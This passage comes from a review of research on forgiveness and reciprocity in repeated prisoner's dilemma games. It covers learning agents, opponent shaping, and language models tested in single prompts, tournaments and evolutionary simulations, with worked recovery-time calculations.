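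The difference between this result and the defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform population is hard to explain. The noise that random meetings add to learning cannot be the only reason, because cooperation still spread when McAvoy and colleagues solved their model for an infinite population, in which players follow the average gradient over all possible partners. Their starting strategies may have helped, because the initial probabilities tended to lie close to 0 or 1, which puts more players near TFT. But evenly spread starting strategies gave similar results, although in the larger memory-one space. In both studies, two gradient learners that only meet each other usually learn to defect.

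### Shaping the other's learning

Opponent shaping is a way to get a single pair of learning agents to cooperate. A shaping agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other agent will learn, instead of treating that agent as fixed, as a naive learner does. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

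Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategies and V₁ the first agent's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes it to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take next. This step depends on θ₁ because the opponent learns from how the first agent treats it. The LOLA update therefore has an extra term, the product of the effect of θ₂ on V₁ and the effect of θ₁ on the opponent's gradient.

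In the donation game, shaping favours reciprocity because the opponent learns to cooperate if the agent's own p − q is above c/b. With c/b = 1/2, an agent that plays (0.6, 0.4) teaches its opponent to defect. It can change this by raising p, lowering q, or both. A naive learner in a pair would never move p and q in opposite directions, since both parts of its gradient have the same sign. Shaping thus gives an agent a new reason to retaliate and to forgive less, because lowering q widens the gap between p and q.

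Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with memory-one strategies in 50 runs. Each agent scored −1 point a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Both agents | Consistent with TFT | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

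The percentages are a loose measure because naive learners score about 20% even though nearly all of them defect. Foerster and colleagues plot the learned probabilities of cooperating but don't list their values. With exact gradients, most LOLA agents cooperated in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after exploiting the other agent. They defected after being exploited and after mutual defection, so their probabilities were close to TFT's (1, 0, 1, 0). *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts unexpected results from AI research, reports that this strategy surprised the researchers.

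LOLA agents return to cooperation when the other side does, without being rewarded specifically for doing so, but they are not lenient. Two of them would be as prone to cycles of retaliation as any other pair of TFT players. Training gave them little incentive to avoid these cycles. Its discount factor of 0.96 corresponds to games of about 25 rounds, and once the learned probabilities of cooperating are close to 0 and 1, most games of that length contain few or no accidental defections.

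Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 points and its opponent −1.54. The LOLA agent had moved its opponent away from full defection and gained more from the change than the opponent did. Later methods do this more effectively.

### From reciprocity to extortion

Later researchers tried to fix technical weaknesses in LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents each wrongly assume the other is naive, and describes their behaviour as "arrogant". It makes each agent's assumptions consistent with how the other actually learns. According to *LOQA* (2024), SOS combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, a variant based on an optimisation technique that limits the size of each update.

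Other agents anticipate more than one step of an opponent's learning. In M-FOS (2022), a second-level agent treats each complete game as a single move in a larger game and learns to steer an opponent over many rounds of learning. SHAPER (2024) does this with a single network that retains information from earlier games.

The most recent method, DUOS, learns the update rule itself. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to decide after each match how another agent should change its strategy. The network sees only that agent's own experience and payoff table, not its opponent's strategy or rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, DUOS treated different opponents very differently:

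- Against a naive learner, both sides at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%.
- Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

The naive learner's cooperation depended on DUOS changing its strategy over time. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. Cooperation between copies of DUOS is less surprising because both copies received the average of their two payoffs during training, which rewarded joint success but not forgiveness as such. The main results are cooperation rates, which do not show how DUOS responds to a single defection by a partner that normally cooperates.

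Game theorists call a strategy extortionate if it makes cooperation the other side's most profitable response but keeps the larger share of the gains. DUOS treats naive learners this way. Learning agents may even come to cooperate through extortion. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against random memory-one strategies, without being told which was which.

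Weis and colleagues examined why the networks learned to cooperate with each other. Networks that faced only the random strategies learned to identify an opponent within a game and adapt to it. Because they adapted, they were vulnerable, and a new network trained against one of them learned to extort it. When two extorting networks then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. With one of the two learning methods, though, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

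Cooperation depended on training against varied opponents. Networks that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did networks that were given information about their opponent's identity. The agents received no specific reward for cooperating, but their cooperation came from each being able to penalize defection, and tolerance of defection played no obvious part. Studies of shaping mostly measure payoffs and cooperation rates, and seldom test whether a pair recovers from a mistake.

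### Language models trained on repeated dilemmas

Language models begin with habits learned from human text, and further training can remove them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They called the two moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played against itself and was rewarded only for its own points. Mutual defection gave each player 1 point a round. All the models began with scores above that and drifted down towards it.

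In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also found that two copies of a small Gemma model settled on mutual defection. They then turned one copy into a shaper. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after five games of 20 rounds, while its opponent updated after each game. The shaper learned to steer its opponent into a position it could exploit. Shaping improved results for both agents only in games where their interests were closer, such as a modified prisoner's dilemma that favours cooperation.

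Rewarding a model for more than its own points changes the outcome. Piche and colleagues tried the simplest moral reward, the sum of both players' points. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting adds 3 points to that sum if the other player defects and 1 if the other player cooperates. Because the reward favours cooperating in any single round, whatever the other player does, forgiveness that results from it is not emergent.

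They tested this reward in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Two models trained on the sum of both players' points earned about 50 points each, almost the maximum. Against a model trained on its own points, the cooperative model earned 17.5 and its opponent 50.6. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes the same trade-off in earlier studies, where moral training encouraged cooperation but could leave models easier to exploit.

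*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o, without reinforcement, to reproduce the choices a morally motivated player would make in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. The researchers calculated those choices with a formula, so any forgiveness among them came from the formula.

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term that involves the other agent's advantage, A₂:

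credit for the move in round t = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently, and β sets the weight of the new term. This term gives extra credit to moves that help the other agent if the agent has done well, and to moves that hurt the other agent if the agent has done badly.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has just scored 2 points below average because the other exploited it. The bracket is −1.8, so training favours retaliation. If the other then cooperates and the agent scores 2 points above average, the bracket becomes 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18, because recent rounds count for more. Training then favours cooperation again.

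The models learned this pattern. In one game, a trained model defected in round 3 after the other player had defected, then cooperated in rounds 4 and 5 once its partner had gone back to cooperating. In a game of Trust-and-Split, it punished a greedy partner in round 7 and cooperated again in round 9. Qwen models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the new term. In Trust-and-Split, a new model trained against one of these models, held fixed, could not exploit it and learned to cooperate, while a new model trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. However, two of the eight Trust-and-Split training runs ended in persistent greed.

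This return to cooperation was only partly unrewarded. The models received no bonus for making peace, and each one's points came only from its own results. But the learning rule reinforces answering good treatment with good and bad with bad, so reciprocity is closer to being designed in than it was for Wolfe and Plotkin's agents. When β was too large, models could even increase the new term by making their own results worse, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive one.

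The rule also does not track which agent caused a loss. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, in which the agent's recent results are multiplied by the advantage of every other agent. An agent exploited by one partner therefore earns credit for hurting the others too, much as crosstalk spreads retaliation to players who did nothing wrong.

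Piche and colleagues used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which every move was carried out as chosen. No defection was accidental, so training gave the models no incentive to learn leniency. If two of these models follow TFT as closely as the examples suggest, a single flipped move would lead to alternating defections, as it would between any two TFT players.

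## Language models tested one decision at a time

Most language models were never trained to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so their response to a defection depends on the text they learned from and their general training as assistants. Games between two models often reveal little about forgiveness, because there is nothing to forgive if neither model defects. Researchers can instead describe a defection to a model and ask for its next move.

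*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 one decision at a time. The prompt called the moves L and R and listed Axelrod's payoffs, but did not mention the prisoner's dilemma or cooperation. It stated what both players had done in the previous round and asked for a single letter, with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for each possible outcome of that round, and the table shows how often it chose L, the cooperative move.

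| Model | After CC | After CD (it was exploited) | After DC (it exploited the other) | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), roughly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | WSLS, roughly |
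| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim |

In the first round, Gemini cooperated 82% of the time and the other four models always did. All five also cooperated after every round of mutual cooperation, so their games with each other would look much the same until one of them made a mistake.

Only Llama was ever lenient. The models differed more in contrition. After exploiting the other player, Claude and Llama almost always cooperated, GPT-5 did so about half the time, and Gemini and GPT-4o hardly ever did. The strategy names are approximate. A true GTFT player, for example, would cooperate equally often after CD and DD, but Llama cooperated twice as often after DD.

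The intermediate percentages are also hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero for every model except GPT-5. At that setting a model should always give its most likely answer, but tiny numerical differences between runs can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Llama's 26% therefore probably reflects a near tie between its two answers rather than a policy of forgiving one defection in four.

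### One mistake between two copies

These percentages are enough to calculate how two copies of a model would recover from a mistake. The results below come from that calculation, because Pal and colleagues did not test recovery in actual play.

GPT-5 is the simplest case. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the exploited copy always defects. The copy that erred cooperates with probability 0.54, which swaps their roles, and defects again with probability 0.46. Once both have defected in the same round, both cooperate in the next. It takes an average of 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 rounds to reach a joint defection and one more to return to cooperation, so recovery takes 3.2 rounds on average.

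Gemini's copies can fail to get out of mutual defection, so the calculation needs two unknowns. Let a be the expected number of rounds until both cooperate when one player has just defected, and d the number when both have. After DD, each copy cooperates with probability 0.42, so both do with probability 0.176, exactly one does with probability 0.487, and neither does with probability 0.336. After a one-sided defection, the exploited copy always defects and the other cooperates only 2% of the time. This gives

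a = 1 + 0.02a + 0.98d

d = 1 + 0.487a + 0.336d.

The solution is d = 8.5 and a = 9.5. The table gives the same calculation for all five models. Its last column is for a long game in which 1% of moves flip by accident.

| Two copies of | Rounds until both cooperate again | Points the pair loses per mistake | Average per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.94 |
| Llama | 3.9 | 4.1 | 2.96 |
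| Gemini | 9.5 | 26.5 | 2.78 |
| Claude | No recovery without another mistake | 1 in every round | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o | No recovery without another mistake | 1 at first, then 4 in every round | 1.04 |

GPT-5 recovers faster than Llama but loses more in the process, because its copies both defect for a round first. Claude and GPT-4o don't recover on their own. Claude's copies take turns exploiting each other, as Forgiver players do when they move simultaneously, until another mistake by either copy ends the cycle. GPT-4o's copies keep defecting until both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds at this error rate.

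The recovery times are uncertain because there are only 50 answers per situation. Varying only the most influential percentage for each model within its 95% confidence interval gives recovery times of 2.7 to 4.0 rounds for GPT-5, 2.6 to 6.3 for Llama and 5.8 to 17.9 for Gemini. The order of GPT-5 and Llama could easily be reversed.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a model's choice depends only on the last round. Pal and colleagues also tested the models with prompts that described the last two rounds. Based on those answers, two copies of Llama would recover in 1.2 rounds on average and two copies of GPT-5 in 5.7, while Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude would never recover without another mistake.

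Claude's behavior changed the most. It cooperated every time when it saw only that it had just exploited the other player, but never when it could also see that both had cooperated the round before. Two copies would fall into a four-round cycle: both defect, one cooperates and gets exploited, both defect again, and then the other cooperates and gets exploited. Each would average 1.75 points a round. So the strategy depends on how much history the prompt includes, and in a real game a model would usually see more than two rounds.

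### How the strategies shift

In their first prompt, Pal and colleagues described the length of the interaction only as "several rounds". They then added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round: 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. In theory, players should forgive less in shorter games.

Claude answered as before at all four values. This is a mistake, though a small one in long games. A player that always defects against Forgiver alternates between 5 points and 1 point, which averages 3 points per round, the same as cooperating. But the 5 comes first, so defecting is better whenever any round could be the last. At a 50% chance of ending, always defecting against Forgiver earns an expected 7.3 points per game, compared with 6 for cooperating.

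Even at a stopping probability of 1%, which means 100 rounds on average, Llama became a Grim player that never cooperated after any defection by either side. Two copies of it would now never recover from a mistake, where previously they would have recovered in about four rounds. Since 100 rounds is no shorter than "several rounds", the cause must be the wording, not the length of the game.

GPT-5 adjusted more sensibly. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated 86% of the time when the stopping probability was 1% and 18% of the time when it was 50%. The 86% is higher than the 54% in the original test, but this extra contrition would slow recovery from a feud between two copies of GPT-5. A copy given only one round of history cannot distinguish its partner's retaliation from an unprovoked defection, so it retaliates in turn. The feud ends only when the copy that defected last defects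 again, because both then defect in the same round and return to cooperation together. This would take 8.1 rounds on average at 86%, compared with 3.2 at 54%.

The supplementary tables give conflicting figures for Gemini and GPT-4o. But in both sets, Gemini cooperated on the first move less often as the stopping probability rose, and how often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection went up and down without a clear trend.

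In another set of tests, Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points, and defecting earned a player x points more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. This is the donation game with a benefit of 10 and a cost of x, with a constant added to every payoff. The table shows how often each model cooperated after mutual defection.

| Cost of cooperating | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini | GPT-4o |
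|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 72% | 94% |
| 3 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 100% | 74% | 86% | 2% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 44% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 48% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Every model except Claude became less willing to restart cooperation as the cost of cooperating rose. After being exploited, all the models except Llama defected in all 50 trials at every cost from 1 to 9. This was far stricter than necessary at a cost of 1, where a reactive player could forgive almost 90% of defections before anyone gained by exploiting it. Llama cooperated after being exploited in 86% of trials at a cost of 1. That rate fell to 10% at a cost of 5, then rose to 44% at a cost of 8, where the theoretical limit on forgiveness is 20%.

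Adding a single sentence to the prompt had a larger effect than any change in the payoffs. The table lists the closest strategy for some of the sentences Pal and colleagues tried.

| Added sentence | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | ALLD | WSLS | Grim | ALLD | ALLD |
| "Think about winning." | ALLD | Grim | Grim | ALLD | ALLD |
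| "Play like a pro." | WSLS | WSLS | Grim | Grim | Grim |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | ALLC | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | ALLC | ALLC | Forgiver | ALLC | ALLC |

Three of the models switched to defecting nearly all the time when given the first of these sentences. It should have made no difference, since the prompt already defined a player's reward as its total number of points. The sentence seems to have served as a cue about what kind of player to be.

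The sentences about fairness and sainthood show that the models can be lenient when asked. When told to think about fair outcomes, Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 trials after being exploited, up from none in the original test. The other four models still almost always retaliated but became fully or almost fully contrite.

Pal and colleagues also tested the models on a game with only one round, where a player's choice cannot affect later behaviour. Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o never cooperated and Gemini cooperated 16% of the time, but Llama cooperated in all 50 trials. Llama's leniency in the repeated game may therefore have little to do with the value of future cooperation.

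### An opponent that defects once

An earlier experiment had found Grim-like behaviour in actual games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining round.

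The researchers changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, lengthened the games and added cover stories. GPT-4 still tended not to forgive, although two of the versions with coins produced somewhat more joint cooperation.

It is unclear whether this counts as unforgiving. GPT-4 knew that the game would last ten rounds, and the standard prediction for a game with a known end is that players defect in every round. The program also never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving at once. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

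Greed does not fully explain GPT-4's behavior, however. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in every round and earned 80 points, although defecting would have earned it 100. If an opponent defected even once, GPT-4 started exploiting it instead of continuing to cooperate.

GPT-4 resumed cooperation when the prompt mentioned possible mistakes. Each time it forgave this program, it lost 2 points and gained nothing later. Mentioning mistakes changed neither the payoffs nor the program's behaviour, so GPT-4 was responding to a reason for forgiving that would apply in many other games but did not help it in this one.

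Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o with different payoffs and no stated number of rounds, and its answers fit the same Grim pattern. They report that when told of even a small chance that the game would end, GPT-4 defected in every round in the earlier study, while GPT-4o kept cooperating.

### How much defection older models tolerate

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, asked how often an opponent can defect before a model stops cooperating. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times.

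- Llama 2 mostly defected against opponents that defected more than about 40% of the time. Its behaviour changed abruptly as that rate fell, and below about 30% it came close to always cooperating.
- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20–40% of rounds even against opponents that mostly defected, but it did not reach full cooperation against one that never did.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, and then it cooperated almost all the time.

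Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving when opponents rarely defect. But these opponents act at random, regardless of how they are treated, so a player gains nothing by forgiving them and earns the most by always defecting. The experiment measures tolerance of a given rate of defection, which is related to leniency, but it does not test whether two players can restore cooperation after it breaks down.

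Some apparent forgiveness was a failure to use the available information. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds. But if the prompt contained the full history of the game, it then began to cooperate more and more, and after round 50 it always cooperated. When the researchers showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. They suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive-sounding options and struggled to draw conclusions from long prompts, so they used the ten-round window in their main experiments.

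### People under the same conditions

People are more lenient than most of these models, particularly when they know mistakes happen. The ranges given earlier for human players combined several payoff settings and experiments. Fudenberg and colleagues also made a comparison in which only the error rate changed and the benefit of cooperation stayed at four times its cost.

| Chance that a move flips | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Cooperated overall |
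|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

In this cleaner comparison, errors made people more lenient and more likely to return to cooperation. Oddly, people were somewhat more forgiving at the lower of the two error rates, although the difference in returning to cooperation could be due to chance. Many of them said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment in a project on the reliability of laboratory economics.

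The nearest equivalent for language models is a prompt from Pal and colleagues describing two rounds, in which both players cooperated in the first and the other player defected in the second. Llama cooperated next in 76% of trials, and the other four models never did. In the experiment above, people playing without errors cooperated in this situation 42% of the time, though people did so less often in some other error-free experiments. Pal and colleagues never mentioned mistakes in their prompts, so their results don't show whether newer models would become more lenient if told about them, as people and GPT-4 did.

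People and the models also used different kinds of strategies. When one move in 16 flipped, an estimated two thirds of the human players used tit-for-two-tats or a version that waits for three defections in a row. At the higher error rate, Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used WSLS. They had expected people to find it odd to cooperate after both sides defected, as WSLS does. GPT-5 and Claude cooperated after mutual defection in every trial of the original test.

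### Reasoning or recall

Models may give these answers because they work out which choice has the best payoff, or because they have read about the game. Researchers use neutral wording to limit the second possibility, and it does remove one large distortion. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested copies of four open models over 50 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. Llama 3 70B and two Qwen models cooperated in every round. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs barely changed this, but renaming the moves from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to between 36% and 52%.

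Most of the apparently perfect cooperation therefore came from the wording alone. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the same three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Recall can also make a model less cooperative. A smaller Llama model cooperated in only 2% of rounds when the prompt named the game, but in about half when the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task.

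Pal and colleagues labelled the options L and R, so their models' cooperation cannot come from a bias towards the word "cooperate". The models could still recognise the game, because the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and the set-up of two players with two options over several rounds appear throughout the literature on it. Pal and colleagues also tried less familiar payoffs, which make recognition less likely, and the models still almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation. But a model trained on enough game theory could recognise the game from the order of the payoffs, whatever their values.

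*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model playing against tit-for-tat (TFT). In its written reasoning in round 17, the model correctly suggested that its opponent might be using TFT. It then turned to the idea that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it, and defected. The researchers also decoded words from the model's internal activity, including "strategy" and a Chinese phrase for "some players", and took these as a sign that it recognised an economic game.

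In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models reason about the game. They point out that a model facing an unfamiliar opponent, such as another language model, cannot have memorised the right response. In explaining their choices, the models also referred to how long the game might last and to patterns in the opponent's play, and they sometimes adapted accordingly. The first argument is stronger against the idea that models memorised particular games than against the idea that they memorised a strategy, because a player can apply a rule such as TFT against anyone. Fontana and colleagues caution that a model explains its choice after making it, and that the explanation can be as unreliable as any other output.

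How a model reacts when a well-known strategy stops working is better evidence of whether it calculates from the payoffs or repeats a familiar pattern. Claude kept playing Forgiver when cooperation cost 9 points and produced a benefit of 10. At those payoffs, an opponent that always defects against Forgiver alternates between 19 and 9 points, averaging 14. Mutual cooperation earns 10, so Claude's strategy rewarded defection. A player calculating from the payoffs would have noticed this.

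GPT-5's choices look more like the result of calculation. It was less likely to restart cooperation when doing so meant giving up more of its payoff, it never cooperated in the one-round game, and in games with a known length of ten rounds it defected only in the last. But textbooks on the subject explain why a player should defect in the last round, so this behaviour too could come from the model's training text.

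The two-round prompts are harder to answer from memory, because researchers have published much less about strategies that use two rounds. Pal and colleagues found that Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced partner strategies on these prompts, which cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and give no opponent a reason to defect. But of those three models, only GPT-5 would return to cooperating with its copy after a single mistake.

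## Populations and tournaments of language models

Researchers enter language models in tournaments to test whether a model's way of responding to defection succeeds against other players, which its answers to single prompts don't show. They then make more copies of the successful models. The models don't learn from one match to the next, so selection changes only how many copies of each there are.

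### Models from three companies in one tournament

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Six began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Every agent played every other. Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 earlier moves by both players. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. Between the five phases, strategies that had scored well above average gained copies, and those that had scored well below average lost them.

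The table shows how often the two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperated in the round after a one-sided defection.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini, after being exploited | GPT-4o mini, after exploiting | Gemini, after being exploited | Gemini, after exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 33% | 3% | 20% |
| 25% | 19% | 56% | 2% | 13% |
| 75% | 17% (1 case in 6) | No cases | 0% | 0% |
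| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 23% | 45% | 11% | 19% |

As matches got shorter, Gemini became less lenient and less contrite, as it should in theory, while GPT-4o mini became more so. With these payoffs, the limit on generosity for generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) falls from 26% to 11% when the chance of the match ending after each round rises from 10% to 25%. GPT-4o mini doesn't strictly play GTFT, since it often keeps defecting after it has retaliated, but it had no strategic reason to become more lenient.

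When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, defection was the best reply to any strategy, because even Grim's permanent retaliation would rarely last long enough to matter. Gemini cooperated in 2% of rounds and grew from 2 copies to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat (TFT) that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 96% of rounds, had died out by the third phase.

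GPT-4o mini did better in longer matches. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it grew to three copies and Gemini stayed at two, while a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy ended with seven. With a 25% chance, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a stable balance, but rounding may explain it. By their formula, a strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below.

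The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped all the classic strategies except the inferring program and the random player. Each of the five types started with four copies, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages, assuming that a model responds the same way to every opponent.

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection | Rounds for two copies to recover from a mistake | Points per match for a constant defector against it |
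|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 2.8 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 | 19 |

Matches lasted about ten rounds on average, so only two copies of Claude playing each other would usually have time to return to cooperation after a defection. Claude was also the only one of the three models that was too forgiving. A constant defector would have scored more against it than a steady cooperator, which earns about 30 points in a match of this length, but no constant defector took part. Gemini and the inferring program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude, the most forgiving model, thus did better than the moderately forgiving GPT-4o mini and slightly worse than the unforgiving Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran this tournament only once.

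These percentages depend on the opponents as well as the models. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47% of the defections against it here, compared with 16% in the earlier tournament with the same chance of ending. Its instructions had not changed, but it no longer met opponents such as a program that defects in every other round. The figures also count an opponent's first and later defections together, so they cannot show whether a model forgives a single defection but retaliates against repeated ones.

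### Models that write whole strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. The paper cites earlier evidence that models choosing one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A written strategy also lets users inspect what an agent will do before they deploy it.

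The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. One kind of prompt described the game directly, a second also had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and a third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt, and GPT-4o turned these into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

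Most cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating after several consecutive rounds of mutual defection.

Willis and colleagues did not measure forgiveness, but the payoffs in noisy matches indicate it indirectly. The table shows the average points per round when two of a model's cooperative strategies played each other.

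| Prompt | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, 10% noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| With self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Disguised | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this error rate, two TFT players average 2.25 points, two GTFT players 2.74, and two players that always cooperate 2.89. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies therefore recovered from mistakes much better than TFT does. Aggressive strategies averaged only 2.17 points against those from the direct prompt, so GPT-4o's strategies were not cooperating unconditionally. With two of the three prompts, Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than TFT, although they had cooperated almost perfectly without noise. One possible reason is that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. Accidental defections push these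 totals apart, which could make a strategy retaliate long after the mistake.

To study selection, Willis and colleagues ran a Moran process until all the agents had the same attitude. For every match, each agent randomly drew one of the 25 strategies with its attitude. Agents passed on only their attitude, so selection could favour cooperative agents over aggressive ones, but not a forgiving cooperative strategy over an unforgiving one.

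### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three prompts. For each of the twelve combinations, the simulation ran 500 times with 12 agents, in four conditions. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over.

| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start | Moves that flip | Expected by chance | Average of the twelve | Range |
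|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

When the attitudes started in equal numbers and there was no noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly won in the other two. Noise increased the share of aggressive wins in all twelve. With an aggressive majority and noise, the aggressive attitude won 52% to 77% of the time.

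If payoffs made no difference, each agent would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the final population, and an attitude that started with eight of the twelve agents would win two thirds of the time. The noisy results are close to this chance baseline. In most combinations, noise removed the disadvantage of being aggressive but did not make it an advantage. Only three of the twelve combinations in the published table exceeded the 67% baseline, at 70%, 73% and 77%, and the lowest of these could easily be due to chance.

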